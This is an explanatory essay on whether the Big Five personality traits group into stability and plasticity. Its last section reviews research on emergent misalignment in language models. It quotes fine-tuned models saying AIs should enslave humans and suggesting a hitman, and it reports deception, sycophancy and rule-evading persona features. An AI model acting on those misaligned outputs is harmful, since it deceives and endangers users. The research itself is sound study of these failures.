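Both answers can come from one data set because rotation changes the correlation between factors without changing how well they reproduce the data. DeYoung's factors are about 75 degrees apart, and rotating each one outwards by nearly 8 degrees makes them uncorrelated. The table gives some of the loadings implied by DeYoung's figures, before and after this rotation.

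| Facet | Factors correlate .27: extraversion / openness | Factors independent: extraversion / openness |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | .95 / -.29 | .91 / -.16 |
| Boldness | .95 / -.17 | .92 / -.04 |
| Novelty seeking | .53 / .36 | .58 / .43 |
| Imagination | .16 / .60 | .24 / .62 |
| Inquisitiveness | -.08 / .81 | .03 / .79 |
| Fantasy | -.22 / .61 | -.13 / .57 |

Both sets of loadings imply exactly the same correlations among the facets. Sociability and fantasy, for example, correlate about -.21 in both. On the left, the positive correlation between the factors would raise that correlation, but the negative loadings of sociability on openness and fantasy on extraversion offset this. On the right, those negative loadings are smaller, but novelty seeking and imagination mix the two traits more.

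DeYoung acknowledges that the data allow infinitely many rotations, including ones that keep the factors independent, and that oblimin has a setting that controls how correlated the factors can be. The correlation of .27 therefore depends partly on these choices. He prefers oblique rotation because it does not assume that the factors are independent. If they were, he argues, an oblique rotation could still show them as nearly uncorrelated.

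Schimmack's near-zero correlation between extraversion and openness also depends on the decision to set most secondary loadings to zero in the revised model. Sociability, for example, could not have a negative loading on openness to offset a positive correlation between the factors. Apart from novelty seeking, the facets of the two traits hardly correlate on average, and without such negative loadings the model can fit this only with a near-zero correlation between the factors.

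The choice between the models depends partly on what a higher factor should do. Schimmack expects plasticity to make nearly all extraversion facets correlate positively with nearly all openness facets. DeYoung thinks plasticity could raise all of them while influences specific to fantasy or sociability cancel its effect on those facets. This is possible, and few psychologists would expect only one influence on a facet. But if some other influence can always explain a negative correlation, the theory must limit how many such exceptions it allows.

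DeYoung and Schimmack also object to each other's methods. DeYoung thinks adding loadings after seeing the data tends to remove the correlation the model is meant to test, and that the facets came from questionnaires whose designers wanted to keep the traits separate. Schimmack replies that an exploratory analysis is not a proper test unless the researcher checks its fit and compares it with rival models. Schimmack's own model was also exploratory, as the article says, and he left some data unused so that the model could be checked on a new sample.

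Schimmack, who co-wrote the paper on the halo-alpha-beta model, now rejects beta. He writes, "I never really believed in a beta-factor", and says the paper included it mainly under pressure from DeYoung, who reviewed it. DeYoung has since published his reviews, in which he recommended testing halo and the two metatraits together and called the revised paper excellent.

### Novelty seeking as a rival to plasticity

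Novelty seeking strongly affects both analyses. DeYoung's loadings imply that novelty seeking's correlations with the seven extraversion facets average about .42. The 49 correlations between the other seven openness facets and the extraversion facets average about .03. When all eight openness facets count equally, what they have in common correlates about .17 with what the extraversion facets have in common. Without novelty seeking, this correlation falls to about .06.

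Schimmack concludes that novelty seeking should replace plasticity. People high in novelty seeking explore, set new goals and take risks, which is much of what DeYoung attributes to plasticity. But novelty seeking is a narrow trait, and it can reflect both extraversion and openness without linking them. An outgoing person might travel alone to meet people, and a curious person might do so to see unfamiliar places. Both would score high on novelty seeking, even if outgoing people were no more curious than anyone else.

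DeYoung agrees that novelty seeking combines extraversion and openness, but he thinks this makes it a good direct measure of plasticity. He defines plasticity in terms of exploration, so a wish for new experiences should be its clearest marker. He adds that the statistical model describes which scores vary together and cannot show whether extraversion and openness cause novelty seeking or a tendency to explore causes all three.

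The other facets provide a partial test. If plasticity influences extraversion and openness broadly, removing novelty seeking, its best marker, should leave many weaker positive correlations. After subtracting novelty seeking's seven, 17 of the 49 correlations are above .10 and 12 are below -.10. Assertiveness and imagination still correlate at roughly .24, according to DeYoung's loadings, but sociability and fantasy have a negative correlation of about the same size. In this data set, most of the overlap between extraversion and openness comes from novelty seeking, and there is little sign of a broader factor. Halo does not weaken this conclusion, because Schimmack's model corrected these self-reports only for acquiescence, and any remaining halo would have made the correlations more positive.

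Adding facets such as wanting to travel or trying new hobbies would strengthen plasticity, and adding more kinds of fantasy would weaken it. The result therefore depends on how well the chosen facets represent extraversion and openness, the point Schimmack and DeYoung could not agree on.

### What remains when every item can load on every trait?

In a strict confirmatory model, each item can load on only one trait. If an item reflects two traits, the correlation between them has to account for the item's overlap with the second. Exploratory structural equation modelling allows all secondary loadings, so researchers don't have to choose particular ones, and they can still use the usual tests of fit.

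Richardson and colleagues compared the methods using 1,805 American adults' self-ratings on 26 adjectives. They found 35 secondary loadings above .10, 14 of them above .20. The table gives the correlations, with neuroticism reversed.

| Pair of traits | Strict model | Scale scores | All secondary loadings allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | .17 | .14 | -.04 |
| Emotional stability and conscientiousness | .24 | .20 | .17 |
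| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .49 | .27 | .27 |
| Extraversion and openness | .68 | .50 | .44 |
| Average of the six other pairs | .49 | .30 | .25 |

Blended items clearly inflated the correlations in the strict model. The correlation between extraversion and agreeableness changed the most, falling from .83 to .32. Richardson and colleagues concluded that the general factor of personality is probably an artefact, mainly because neuroticism was so weakly related to the other traits.

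The results are mixed for the two metatraits. Extraversion and openness still had the highest correlation of any pair, so blended items did not explain plasticity away. But the three pairs within stability had an average correlation of only .13, lower than the average for pairs that belong to different metatraits. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every item, may be partly responsible. Nearly all the adjectives for each trait are scored in the same direction, so acquiescent people will seem both neurotic and agreeable. This would hide a positive correlation between emotional stability and agreeableness, and would raise the correlation between extraversion and openness. Each set of ratings also came from a single person, so a halo effect may have raised most of the correlations.

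The choice of rotation mattered here too. The last column uses Geomin rotation. When Richardson and colleagues instead specified in advance which loadings should be near zero, the correlation between extraversion and agreeableness rose from .32 to .42. The correlation between extraversion and openness hardly changed, at .43.

DeYoung had already reported a similar analysis of trait words in the comments on Replication Index in 2019. He analysed 700 people's ratings on 395 common adjectives, leaving out purely evaluative words such as "awful", and used an oblique rotation (oblimin). The four correlations that define the metatraits averaged .23 (extraversion and openness correlated .24), while the other six averaged .04. Oblimin doesn't use information about which traits belong to which metatrait, so the rotation doesn't explain why the correlations fell into these two groups. Halo is also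 an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised the other six as well.

Schimmack replied that the words must be a representative sample and that the analysis must control for rating biases. If most items of each trait also loaded on the other trait in the predicted direction, Schimmack would count that as evidence for a higher factor, but calls this check instructive, not definitive. Another approach would be to find causes that influence both traits.

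DeYoung would give up plasticity if good indicators of its two traits did not correlate. He asked for a test with self-ratings and peer ratings on an unbiased selection of trait words. The 2026 study by DeYoung and colleagues was much like this, and the traits still correlated in the two expected groups. This is strong evidence that blended items, halo or acquiescence alone do not produce the metatraits. It leaves open Schimmack's question of whether most of the items share the overlap or it comes from a few traits such as novelty seeking.

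## Do genes, brain chemistry, behaviour and vocabulary support the two factors?

If stability is more than a pattern in ratings, emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness should share some causes or effects. So should extraversion and openness, if plasticity is real. Researchers have looked for these in twins, brain chemistry and behaviour. They have also checked whether the words for personality in different languages fall into the same two groups.

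A correlation with a stability score does not show a link to what the three traits share, because one trait alone can produce it. A hormone that correlates .30 with conscientiousness and 0 with the other two traits will still correlate about .13 with the sum of the three scores. If a hormone relates to the traits only through stability, its correlation with each trait is its correlation with stability times the trait's loading. With the loadings from the first worked example (.7, .6 and .6), a hormone that correlates .30 with stability will correlate .21 with emotional stability and .18 with each of the other two.

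A metatrait score also cannot fit an outcome better than its component scores do together, because a researcher can always weight those scores equally and get the same prediction as their average. In Replication Index, Schimmack points out that averaging extraversion and openness discards whatever is specific to each and hides which of them predicted the outcome. The fair test is whether the metatrait predicts about as well as its traits do when used as separate predictors, and better than any one of them alone.

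### Shared genes in twins

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Researchers test whether two traits share genetic influences by correlating one twin's score on one trait with the other twin's score on the other.

Suppose one twin's agreeableness correlates .16 with the other's conscientiousness in identical pairs and .08 in fraternal pairs. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, the difference comes from genes. Doubling the difference gives .16, the part of the correlation between the two traits that genes explain. If genes account for 45 per cent of the variance in each trait, the genetic influences on the two traits correlate .16 ÷ .45, or about .36.

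Jang, Livesley and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioral genetics of the higher-order factors of the Big Five*, studied 1,209 identical and 701 fraternal twin pairs from Canada, Germany and Japan, who completed the NEO-PI-R, a 240-item Big Five questionnaire. Factor analysis of the five scores gave two factors resembling alpha and beta, and they traced this structure to many genetic influences. Yamagata, Suzuki and colleagues (2006) analysed the same numbers of pairs from the same three countries and extracted five genetic factors. The two results are compatible because some genes could affect one trait and others several.

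But a genetic correlation does not show that a metatrait exists. If being calm makes people kinder, any gene that makes them calmer will also make them kinder. Emotional stability and agreeableness would then share genetic influences even with no factor above them.

The heritability of a metatrait score is even weaker evidence. The sum of two unrelated traits, each 40 per cent heritable, would also be 40 per cent heritable. In *Genetic and Environmental Architecture of Five Factor Model and Super-Factors*, Gigantesco, Fagnani and colleagues (2021) found much the same mix of genetic and environmental influences on the Big Five, alpha, beta and the general factor in 157 Italian twin pairs. This similarity would appear whether or not the metatraits were real. The study's genetic correlations among the Big Five are more relevant, but they came from a list of only 25 adjectives and a small sample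 for a twin study.

### Genes for self-flattery

Each twin usually rates only themselves, so a correlation between one twin's agreeableness and the other's conscientiousness involves two raters. Halo could still contribute to that correlation if the tendency to see oneself favourably is partly genetic, because identical twins would then resemble each other in halo too.

Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness are unrelated, but scores on each load .4 on the rater's halo. If halo correlates .50 in identical twins and .25 in fraternal twins, one twin's agreeableness score will correlate .08 with the other's conscientiousness score in identical pairs and .04 in fraternal pairs. A researcher who doubles the difference will conclude that genes linking the two traits contribute .08 to their correlation, when the genes actually affect how people describe themselves.

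Riemann and Kandler (2010), in *Construct Validation Using Multitrait-Multimethod-Twin Data*, collected both self-reports and peer reports on twins. Genes influenced parts of the scores that appeared in one kind of rating but not the other, especially in the self-reports. The data did not support a general factor of personality, and stability was "at most, a weak trait factor".

McCrae, Yamagata and colleagues (2008) had reached a similar conclusion in *Substance and artifact in the higher-order factors of the Big Five*. They reanalysed a cross-national twin study and American studies with several observers, and added new German twin data collected with several methods. They compared models in which alpha and beta were substantive, heritable parts of personality with models in which they came from evaluative bias. The bias models fitted better in every analysis, by a measure that penalises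 complicated models, and models with both substance and bias fitted slightly better still.

McCrae and colleagues advise researchers looking for the biological basis of personality to concentrate on the Big Five and their facets. DeYoung cites their study as evidence that the metatraits are uncorrelated across informants. These readings are compatible, because a small component of personality can be real and still be a poor place to start looking for genes.

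The twin studies by Jang and colleagues and by Riemann and Kandler used the NEO-PI-R, which may also have made stability look weaker than another questionnaire would have. Among the Toronto students, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated .47 on the list of adjectives but only .20 on the NEO-PI-R, where agreeableness loaded .34 on stability.

### Serotonin and dopamine

DeYoung and colleagues first proposed that stability and plasticity each have a chemical basis in the 2002 Toronto paper. They suggested that stability partly reflects how serotonin works, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. The cells that release serotonin lie mainly in the brainstem, but their fibres reach the cortex and the regions involved in emotion and movement, so it could plausibly affect several traits at once.

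DeYoung and colleagues' evidence came mostly from people with severe problems. Researchers had found low levels of a breakdown product of serotonin in the spinal fluid of aggressive children, people with poor impulse control and violent reoffenders. DeYoung's group took aggression as a sign of low agreeableness, and impulsiveness as a sign of low conscientiousness and low emotional stability. Drugs that increase serotonin activity also relieve depression and anxiety. Tryptophan, which the body converts into serotonin, reduced aggression in very aggressive psychiatric patients.

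For plasticity, they proposed dopamine, which is involved in seeking rewards and responding to anything new. They suggested that dopamine's effects on emotion and movement lead extraverts to explore by doing things, while its effects in the front of the brain lead open people to explore ideas. The most direct link between the two traits was *latent inhibition*, the tendency to ignore things that experience has marked as irrelevant. People high in extraversion or openness show less of it, and it is also lower when dopamine activity is higher.

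DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that serotonin and dopamine are the only two systems involved, and this evidence does not show that either one explains the correlations among the Big Five. A chemical can affect two traits without making them correlate much, because the correlation it produces equals its correlation with one trait multiplied by its correlation with the other. If serotonin correlates .20 with agreeableness and .20 with conscientiousness, it alone would make them correlate only .04.

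Wright and colleagues published a more direct test in *Psychological Science* in 2019. They measured the prolactin response, the rise in the hormone prolactin after a drug stimulates the serotonin system. In their model, people's scores on the three traits defined stability, and stability was related to the prolactin response.

In a reanalysis of the same data, reported in Replication Index, Schimmack fitted a model in which the Big Five were independent and some scores reflected a second trait. The model fitted acceptably, and the prolactin response was significantly related only to conscientiousness. Its link with agreeableness was in the expected direction but not significant (p = .089), and its link with neuroticism was weaker (p = .474). When Schimmack added a direct link between conscientiousness and the prolactin response to the original model, stability was no longer significantly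 related to the response.

The reanalysis fits poorly with DeYoung's account, in which emotional stability is the core of the metatrait and should have the strongest link to serotonin. It does not prove that serotonin affects only conscientiousness, because the difference between a significant link and a nonsignificant one may be due to chance. Schimmack calls the study inconclusive and says its results fit many theories.

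The small size of the links is a bigger problem for the idea that serotonin is the source of stability. Schimmack estimated them at .19 for conscientiousness and .10 for agreeableness, which would produce a correlation of only .019 between the two traits. The prolactin response is an imperfect measure of serotonin activity, so the true figure may be higher. If the response correlated .5 with the serotonin activity that matters for personality, the links would be .38 and .20, and the resulting correlation would be about .08. That is still well below the correlations of .27 and .38 between the two traits in some of the studies already described.

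Schimmack also doubts that all facets of extraversion and openness depend on one dopamine system, since many of them hardly correlate with each other. He suggests looking for dopamine's effects on novelty seeking instead. A link between dopamine and novelty seeking would fit the evidence on exploration about as well as plasticity does, because under either theory, people who seek out new things should respond strongly to novelty.

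### Conformity and the problem of social desirability

DeYoung and colleagues also tested whether the metatraits predict conformity in their two Toronto samples. They expected stable people to conform more, because people who are anxious, hostile or unreliable may find it harder to do what others expect, and plastic people to conform less, because conformity leaves little room for unapproved ideas.

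To measure conformity, they used two questionnaires, Impression Management and the Lie scale, which ask people about common misdeeds such as lying, gossiping, cheating and dropping litter. Psychologists had designed both to detect respondents who exaggerate their virtues.

In the statistical model, stability strongly predicted higher conformity, with coefficients of .98 among the students and .69 in the community sample. Plasticity predicted lower conformity, with coefficients of -.48 and -.42. Together the two metatraits explained 76 per cent of the variance in conformity among the students and 34 per cent in the community sample.

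The table uses the paper's correlations to make a simpler comparison between a stability score and its component traits. It shows how much of the variance in Impression Management each explains, based on the adjective list that both samples completed. The figures are lower than those from the model, which removes measurement error and includes plasticity.

| Predictor | Students | Community sample |
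|---|---|---|
| Best single trait | 13% | 7% |
| Sum of emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness | 20% | 10% |
| The same three traits, each with its own best weight | 20% | 10% |

The sum of the three traits predicts conformity better than any single trait does, and almost as well as the three separate scores used together. We would expect this if conformity depends on what the traits share, and few other findings fit the stability factor as well.

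We would also expect this result if some people exaggerate their virtues. Someone who falsely denies ever gossiping may also claim to be kinder, calmer and more reliable than they are. Schimmack takes the result as evidence that response habits contribute to the correlations among the Big Five. Moralistic self-enhancement, which exaggerates considerate and dutiful qualities in particular, would fit the result. A general halo would not explain it well, because it should have raised extraversion and openness too, and on the adjective list neither correlated with Impression Management by more than .06 in either direction.

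DeYoung and colleagues anticipated this objection. They cite studies in which adjusting personality scores for social desirability made self-reports agree less with observers' ratings. If the adjustment had removed only bias, they should have agreed more. In experiments, people with high social desirability scores were also particularly responsive to others' expectations. These findings are good reasons to think the questionnaires measure some real conformity, but they don't show how much. The Italian study of self-enhancement found both real differences and exaggeration in such scores.

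Some of the overlap may also come from the questionnaires containing similar questions. In the students' NEO-PI-R results, Impression Management correlated .54 with straightforwardness, a facet of agreeableness that concerns honesty, but only .19 with modesty and .11 with tender-mindedness, two other facets of agreeableness. Among the facets of conscientiousness, it correlated .42 with dutifulness and .17 with orderliness. People who admit to lying on one questionnaire will probably admit to it on another. If conformity depended only on stability, its correlations with facets of the same trait should differ only as much as those facets differ in their relation to stability.

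Highly plastic people scored lower on conformity only in comparison with people of equal stability. In the model, plasticity's overall correlation with conformity is its own coefficient plus the product of the correlation between the metatraits and stability's coefficient. That is -.48 + (.45 × .98) = -.04 for the students and -.42 + (.53 × .69) = -.05 for the community sample. Without the adjustment for stability, then, highly plastic people scored almost the same on conformity as everyone else.

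This adjustment is reasonable if stable people really tend to be plastic. But DeYoung later attributed most of the correlation between the metatraits to rater bias. Comparing people of equal stability would then partly mean comparing people who describe themselves equally favourably, which makes plasticity's negative coefficient harder to interpret.

### Does the metatrait predict more than one of its traits?

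Hirsh, DeYoung and Peterson examined a wider range of behaviour in *Metatraits of the Big Five differentially predict engagement and restraint of behavior* (2009), and found that plasticity was associated with doing many kinds of things and stability with holding back from them. This fits DeYoung's view that plasticity serves exploration, which involves doing more, and that stability serves resisting impulses, which involves doing less. It also counts against a single good-to-bad dimension, which would not explain why two desirable metatraits relate to behaviour in opposite directions. But extraverted people do more of almost anything sociable, so extraversion alone could account for much of the link with plasticity.

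The comparison is clearer for intelligence. In *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence*, Kretzschmar, Spengler and colleagues (2018) correlated intelligence with facets, the Big Five, the metatraits and the general factor in samples of 682 and 413 people. On average, openness had the strongest correlation.

Adding extraversion to openness is likely to weaken the correlation with intelligence. In an earlier meta-analysis that Kretzschmar and colleagues describe, general intelligence correlated .33 with openness and less than .10 with extraversion. If extraversion and openness correlate .30, their sum will correlate less than .27 with intelligence. A researcher who measured only plasticity would find a modest link with intelligence and miss that it comes almost entirely from openness.

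Extraversion seems to be the important trait for some outcomes. Sandberg, Frisén and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits Most?*, studied 509 Swedish adolescents, some of whom took part in a school programme about ethnic and racial identity. The programme led to more exploration of identity among adolescents high in plasticity and among those high in extraversion. Plasticity should predict exploration, but the programme relied on talking to classmates and sharing experiences, which would suit extraverts anyway. The result would support plasticity specifically only if openness improved the prediction beyond extraversion alone.

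Some researchers still build the metatraits from each person's own answers alone, without the safeguards of the multi-informant studies. *Big five and higher-order personality traits matter for climate-risk perception* (Kemeni Kambiet, Martinez-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 331 Moroccan cereal farmers' answers to 20 personality questions and related them to how worried the farmers were about climate risks. The standard five-trait model fitted the personality answers poorly, with a fit index of .84, when researchers usually want at least .90.

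Kemeni Kambiet and colleagues then used principal component analysis to combine the traits into stability and plasticity. They kept a component if its eigenvalue was above 1, meaning that it captured more variance than a single trait has. This rule can't test whether plasticity exists, because plasticity combines only two traits. With two traits, the eigenvalue of the larger component is 1 plus the size of their correlation, so any nonzero correlation passes.

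In exploratory analyses, they also combined openness with conscientiousness, and extraversion with agreeableness and neuroticism. Both combinations satisfied the same rule, although neither is a metatrait. Stability's link with climate worry also has a simpler explanation, because proneness to worry is part of low emotional stability. Unless the metatrait is compared with emotional stability alone, the link is not evidence that agreeableness and conscientiousness matter as well.

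### Two factors in the words for personality

The Big Five came from the study of trait words, so it makes sense to look for broader factors in the vocabulary of different languages. When researchers extract only two factors from people's ratings on these words, the two are often similar across languages.

In a 2005 study of Greek, Saucier and colleagues found one factor running from "considerate" and "responsible" to "bad-tempered" and "disrespectful", and another running from "dynamic" and "energetic" to "hesitant" and "boring". De Raad and Barelds found a similar pair in Dutch in 2008. In 2014, Saucier and colleagues reported two such factors across nine languages. They expected the factors to match several other psychological distinctions, such as warmth and competence, but the data only partly confirmed this.

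*Take 2 personality factors* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2018) combined 11 large studies of trait vocabularies in languages including German, Italian, Polish and Hungarian. Altogether, 7,104 people had rated themselves or others on 4,642 trait terms. The two factors were easy to identify in each study, and a joint analysis of 922 terms clearly supported them. But how they related to the Big Five varied between studies.

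| Source | Factor closer to stability | Factor closer to plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Digman | Alpha, socialisation | Beta, personal growth |
| Greek, 2005 | Morality or social propriety | Dynamism |
| Dutch, 2008 | Virtue | Dynamism |
| Nine languages, 2014 | Social self-regulation | Dynamism |
| De Raad and colleagues, 11 vocabularies | Affiliation | Dynamism |

These factors only partly match stability and plasticity. Agreeableness, usually with conscientiousness, is central to the factor in the middle column, and extraversion is central to dynamism. Emotional stability doesn't consistently belong to either factor. An earlier joint analysis of 11 vocabularies found a factor of agreeableness and conscientiousness alongside dynamism, and De Raad and colleagues took those two traits as the core of affiliation. That pairing fits Digman's idea of socialisation better than it fits DeYoung's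 theory.

The factors are not universal either. De Raad and colleagues mention one vocabulary study in which they appeared only when researchers extracted more than two factors, and another in which they did not appear at all.

Finding two factors in a vocabulary also doesn't necessarily mean that the Big Five are correlated. Suppose the five traits are independent, but a language has 40 words each for extraversion and agreeableness and 15 for each of the others. The two largest components will capture extraversion and agreeableness because they have the most words. De Raad and colleagues recognise that traits with many words may emerge more easily, so they also extracted five factors from each vocabulary and looked for broader factors above them, which is closer to Digman's method.

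Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality*, analysed questionnaire answers from 1,336,840 people and found a different pair of factors. Solutions with two and five factors were more consistent across samples than those with three or four. One factor, which they call social adaptation, combines extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The other, spontaneous mentation, combines neuroticism with the introspective side of openness and includes items such as "Love to daydream" and "Worry about things".

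The statistical method probably explains part of the mismatch. It does not allow negative loadings, so it groups items that rise together. In alpha, high neuroticism goes with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. An item such as "Worry about things" would therefore need a negative loading to share a factor with items about kindness and reliability. Because the method has to put such items in a different factor, it could not have recovered alpha from items scored this way, however strong alpha was.

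Zhuang and colleagues found that their two factors predicted patterns of activity across the brain better than Big Five scores did. This does not contradict Schimmack's point about component scores, because the team built its factors from individual items and could therefore use information that is lost when items are averaged into five scores. Having fewer predictors can also improve prediction in new data, because there are fewer weights to estimate. Two broad scores can therefore be useful in brain research, but these two divide the traits differently from stability and plasticity.

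## Why might good and bad behaviour in language models lie on one dimension?

Researchers can deliberately change one trait in a language model and see what happens to the rest, whereas psychologists can mostly only observe which traits go together in people. Training a model to do one specific bad thing has often made it worse in many other ways, as if it had moved along a single dimension from good to bad. Such a dimension would be the counterpart of a general factor of personality. Other experiments suggest that there are several kinds of bad behaviour, which only partly go together.

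### From insecure code to broad harm

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to change how the model handles one kind of task.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and replies. Each reply consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o itself scored each answer for harm.

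The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 per cent. Some answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

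Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the change, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the examples imply. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

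### What each structure predicts

Suppose that dishonesty and harmful advice each load .7 on a factor, and that training makes a model one unit more dishonest. (A unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much models typically differ.) The expected change in harmful advice depends on how the factors are arranged:

| Structure | Expected change in harmful advice |
|---|---|
| Both traits load on one factor | .7 × .7 = .49 |
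| Each loads on its own factor, and the factors correlate .5 | .7 × .5 × .7 = about .25 |
| Each loads on its own factor, and the factors are independent | 0 |

These figures assume that training moves a model along the factor by as much as existing differences between models would lead us to expect. A model one unit more dishonest than average is expected to be .7 units higher on the factor. But training could change only what is specific to dishonesty, and harmful advice would then stay the same under all three structures. If training moved the model only along a single shared factor, harmful advice would change by a full unit. The loadings describe differences between models, so only experiments can show which kind of change a particular training method causes.

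If there is a single factor, then whichever fault researchers train into a model, its other faults should also grow in the same proportions to one another. This prediction holds whatever the exact loadings are. For example, if deception loads twice as strongly as flattery, it should rise twice as much as flattery whether the model is trained on insecure code or bad medical advice. With several factors, the proportions should depend on the training.

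### A shared direction inside the model

Some of the evidence for a single dimension comes from inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in space. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a common way to find a direction in this space that corresponds to misalignment. Researchers take a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question, average the activations over each answer, and subtract one average from the other. They then average these differences over many questions:

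v = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

where mᵢ and aᵢ are the average activations for the misaligned and aligned answers to question i, and N is the number of questions, 50 in this case.

In 2025 Soligo and colleagues compared the directions from models that different training data had made misaligned. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the cosines between them were mostly above .8 (an angle of less than about 37 degrees). Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions would be almost at right angles, with a cosine usually within .03 of zero. Different faults therefore seemed to move the models in much the same direction. Soligo and colleagues also reduced misalignment by removing this direction from a model's activations.

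The directions may be similar partly because the training data were similar. Bad medical, financial and sports advice all involve a user asking for guidance and receiving a harmful answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also reports that directions from models trained on other kinds of data diverged from these. One test used two copies of the same original model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. The removal method therefore worked, but the two kinds of training had not produced the same direction.

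Even a high cosine is hard to interpret, because misaligned answers may also differ from aligned ones in tone or subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* gives this as a reason not to treat the direction as a direct measure of misalignment. Two models could have similar directions just because their bad answers are both curt.

### Characters learned from text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for more specific causes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened each one and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.

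The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity also rose in every misaligned model in the comparison and separated them perfectly from the aligned ones. These results make it a good candidate for a general factor of bad behaviour.

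In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest why such a feature would exist. To predict text well, a model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. Training it as an assistant then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Each further training example counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious character, who would also give harmful advice. If the user asks for insecure code, supplying it is only following instructions, which would explain why Betley and colleagues found no broad harm in that case.

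The Persona Selection Model does not require a single dimension, though. Marks and colleagues note that wrong answers to medical questions fit both a malicious character and a sarcastic one. Characters in text can be cruel but honest, or kind but unreliable, so a model that has learned from them could have as many dimensions of behaviour as they do.

If this account is right, finding stability and plasticity in a language model would be weak evidence that they exist in people. Language models learn from what people have written about one another, which reflects any halo effect and any shared belief that calm people are kind. Traits could go together in a language model because writers assume they do, even if the assumption is false.

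Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits and found that different ways of inducing a trait have different side effects. They think this challenges the strong form of the account.

### Different kinds of misalignment

Wang and colleagues' other nine features are a reason to doubt that everything lies on one dimension. Six of them relate to sarcasm or similar styles, such as understatement and scathing reviews. The directions of the main persona features are more similar than chance would produce, but not identical. This fits a hierarchy in which several kinds of misalignment have something in common. But the researchers selected all ten features for their effect on a single misalignment score, which would favour features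 that resemble one another.

Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of behaviour separately and found that the features affected them differently. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire increased errors. The kind of bad behaviour also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, and models trained on incorrect advice more often gave advice that would harm the user.

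Betley and colleagues had already found a similar split. They compared their models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The second group complied but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, even though they gave harmful answers to innocent ones. If good and bad behaviour lay on a single dimension, a model bad enough to advise murder unprompted should also comply with harmful requests.

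Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened several kinds of feature in four models with publicly available weights: features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas that users invoke to get around a model's rules. Strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Two models could therefore score equally badly on a general test for different reasons.

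Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets, making 104 fine-tuned models, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions and tasks. They left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

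Change = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards has a change of .20 ÷ .40 = .50.

The usual method gives each model one misalignment rate, based on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. This rate correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (rank correlation .84), but it left 40.5 per cent of the variance in the eight separate behaviours unexplained. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically .28, four times what chance variation in the test items would produce.

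The table shows the average changes over the 13 data sets for five of the original models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | .57 | .64 | .73 | .70 | .44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .31 | .45 | .41 | .33 | .13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | .22 | .58 | .27 | .22 | .01 |
| Qwen3-32B | .20 | .33 | .26 | .17 | .17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .08 | .43 | .00 | .01 | .01 |

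(Hallucination means stating invented facts, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.)

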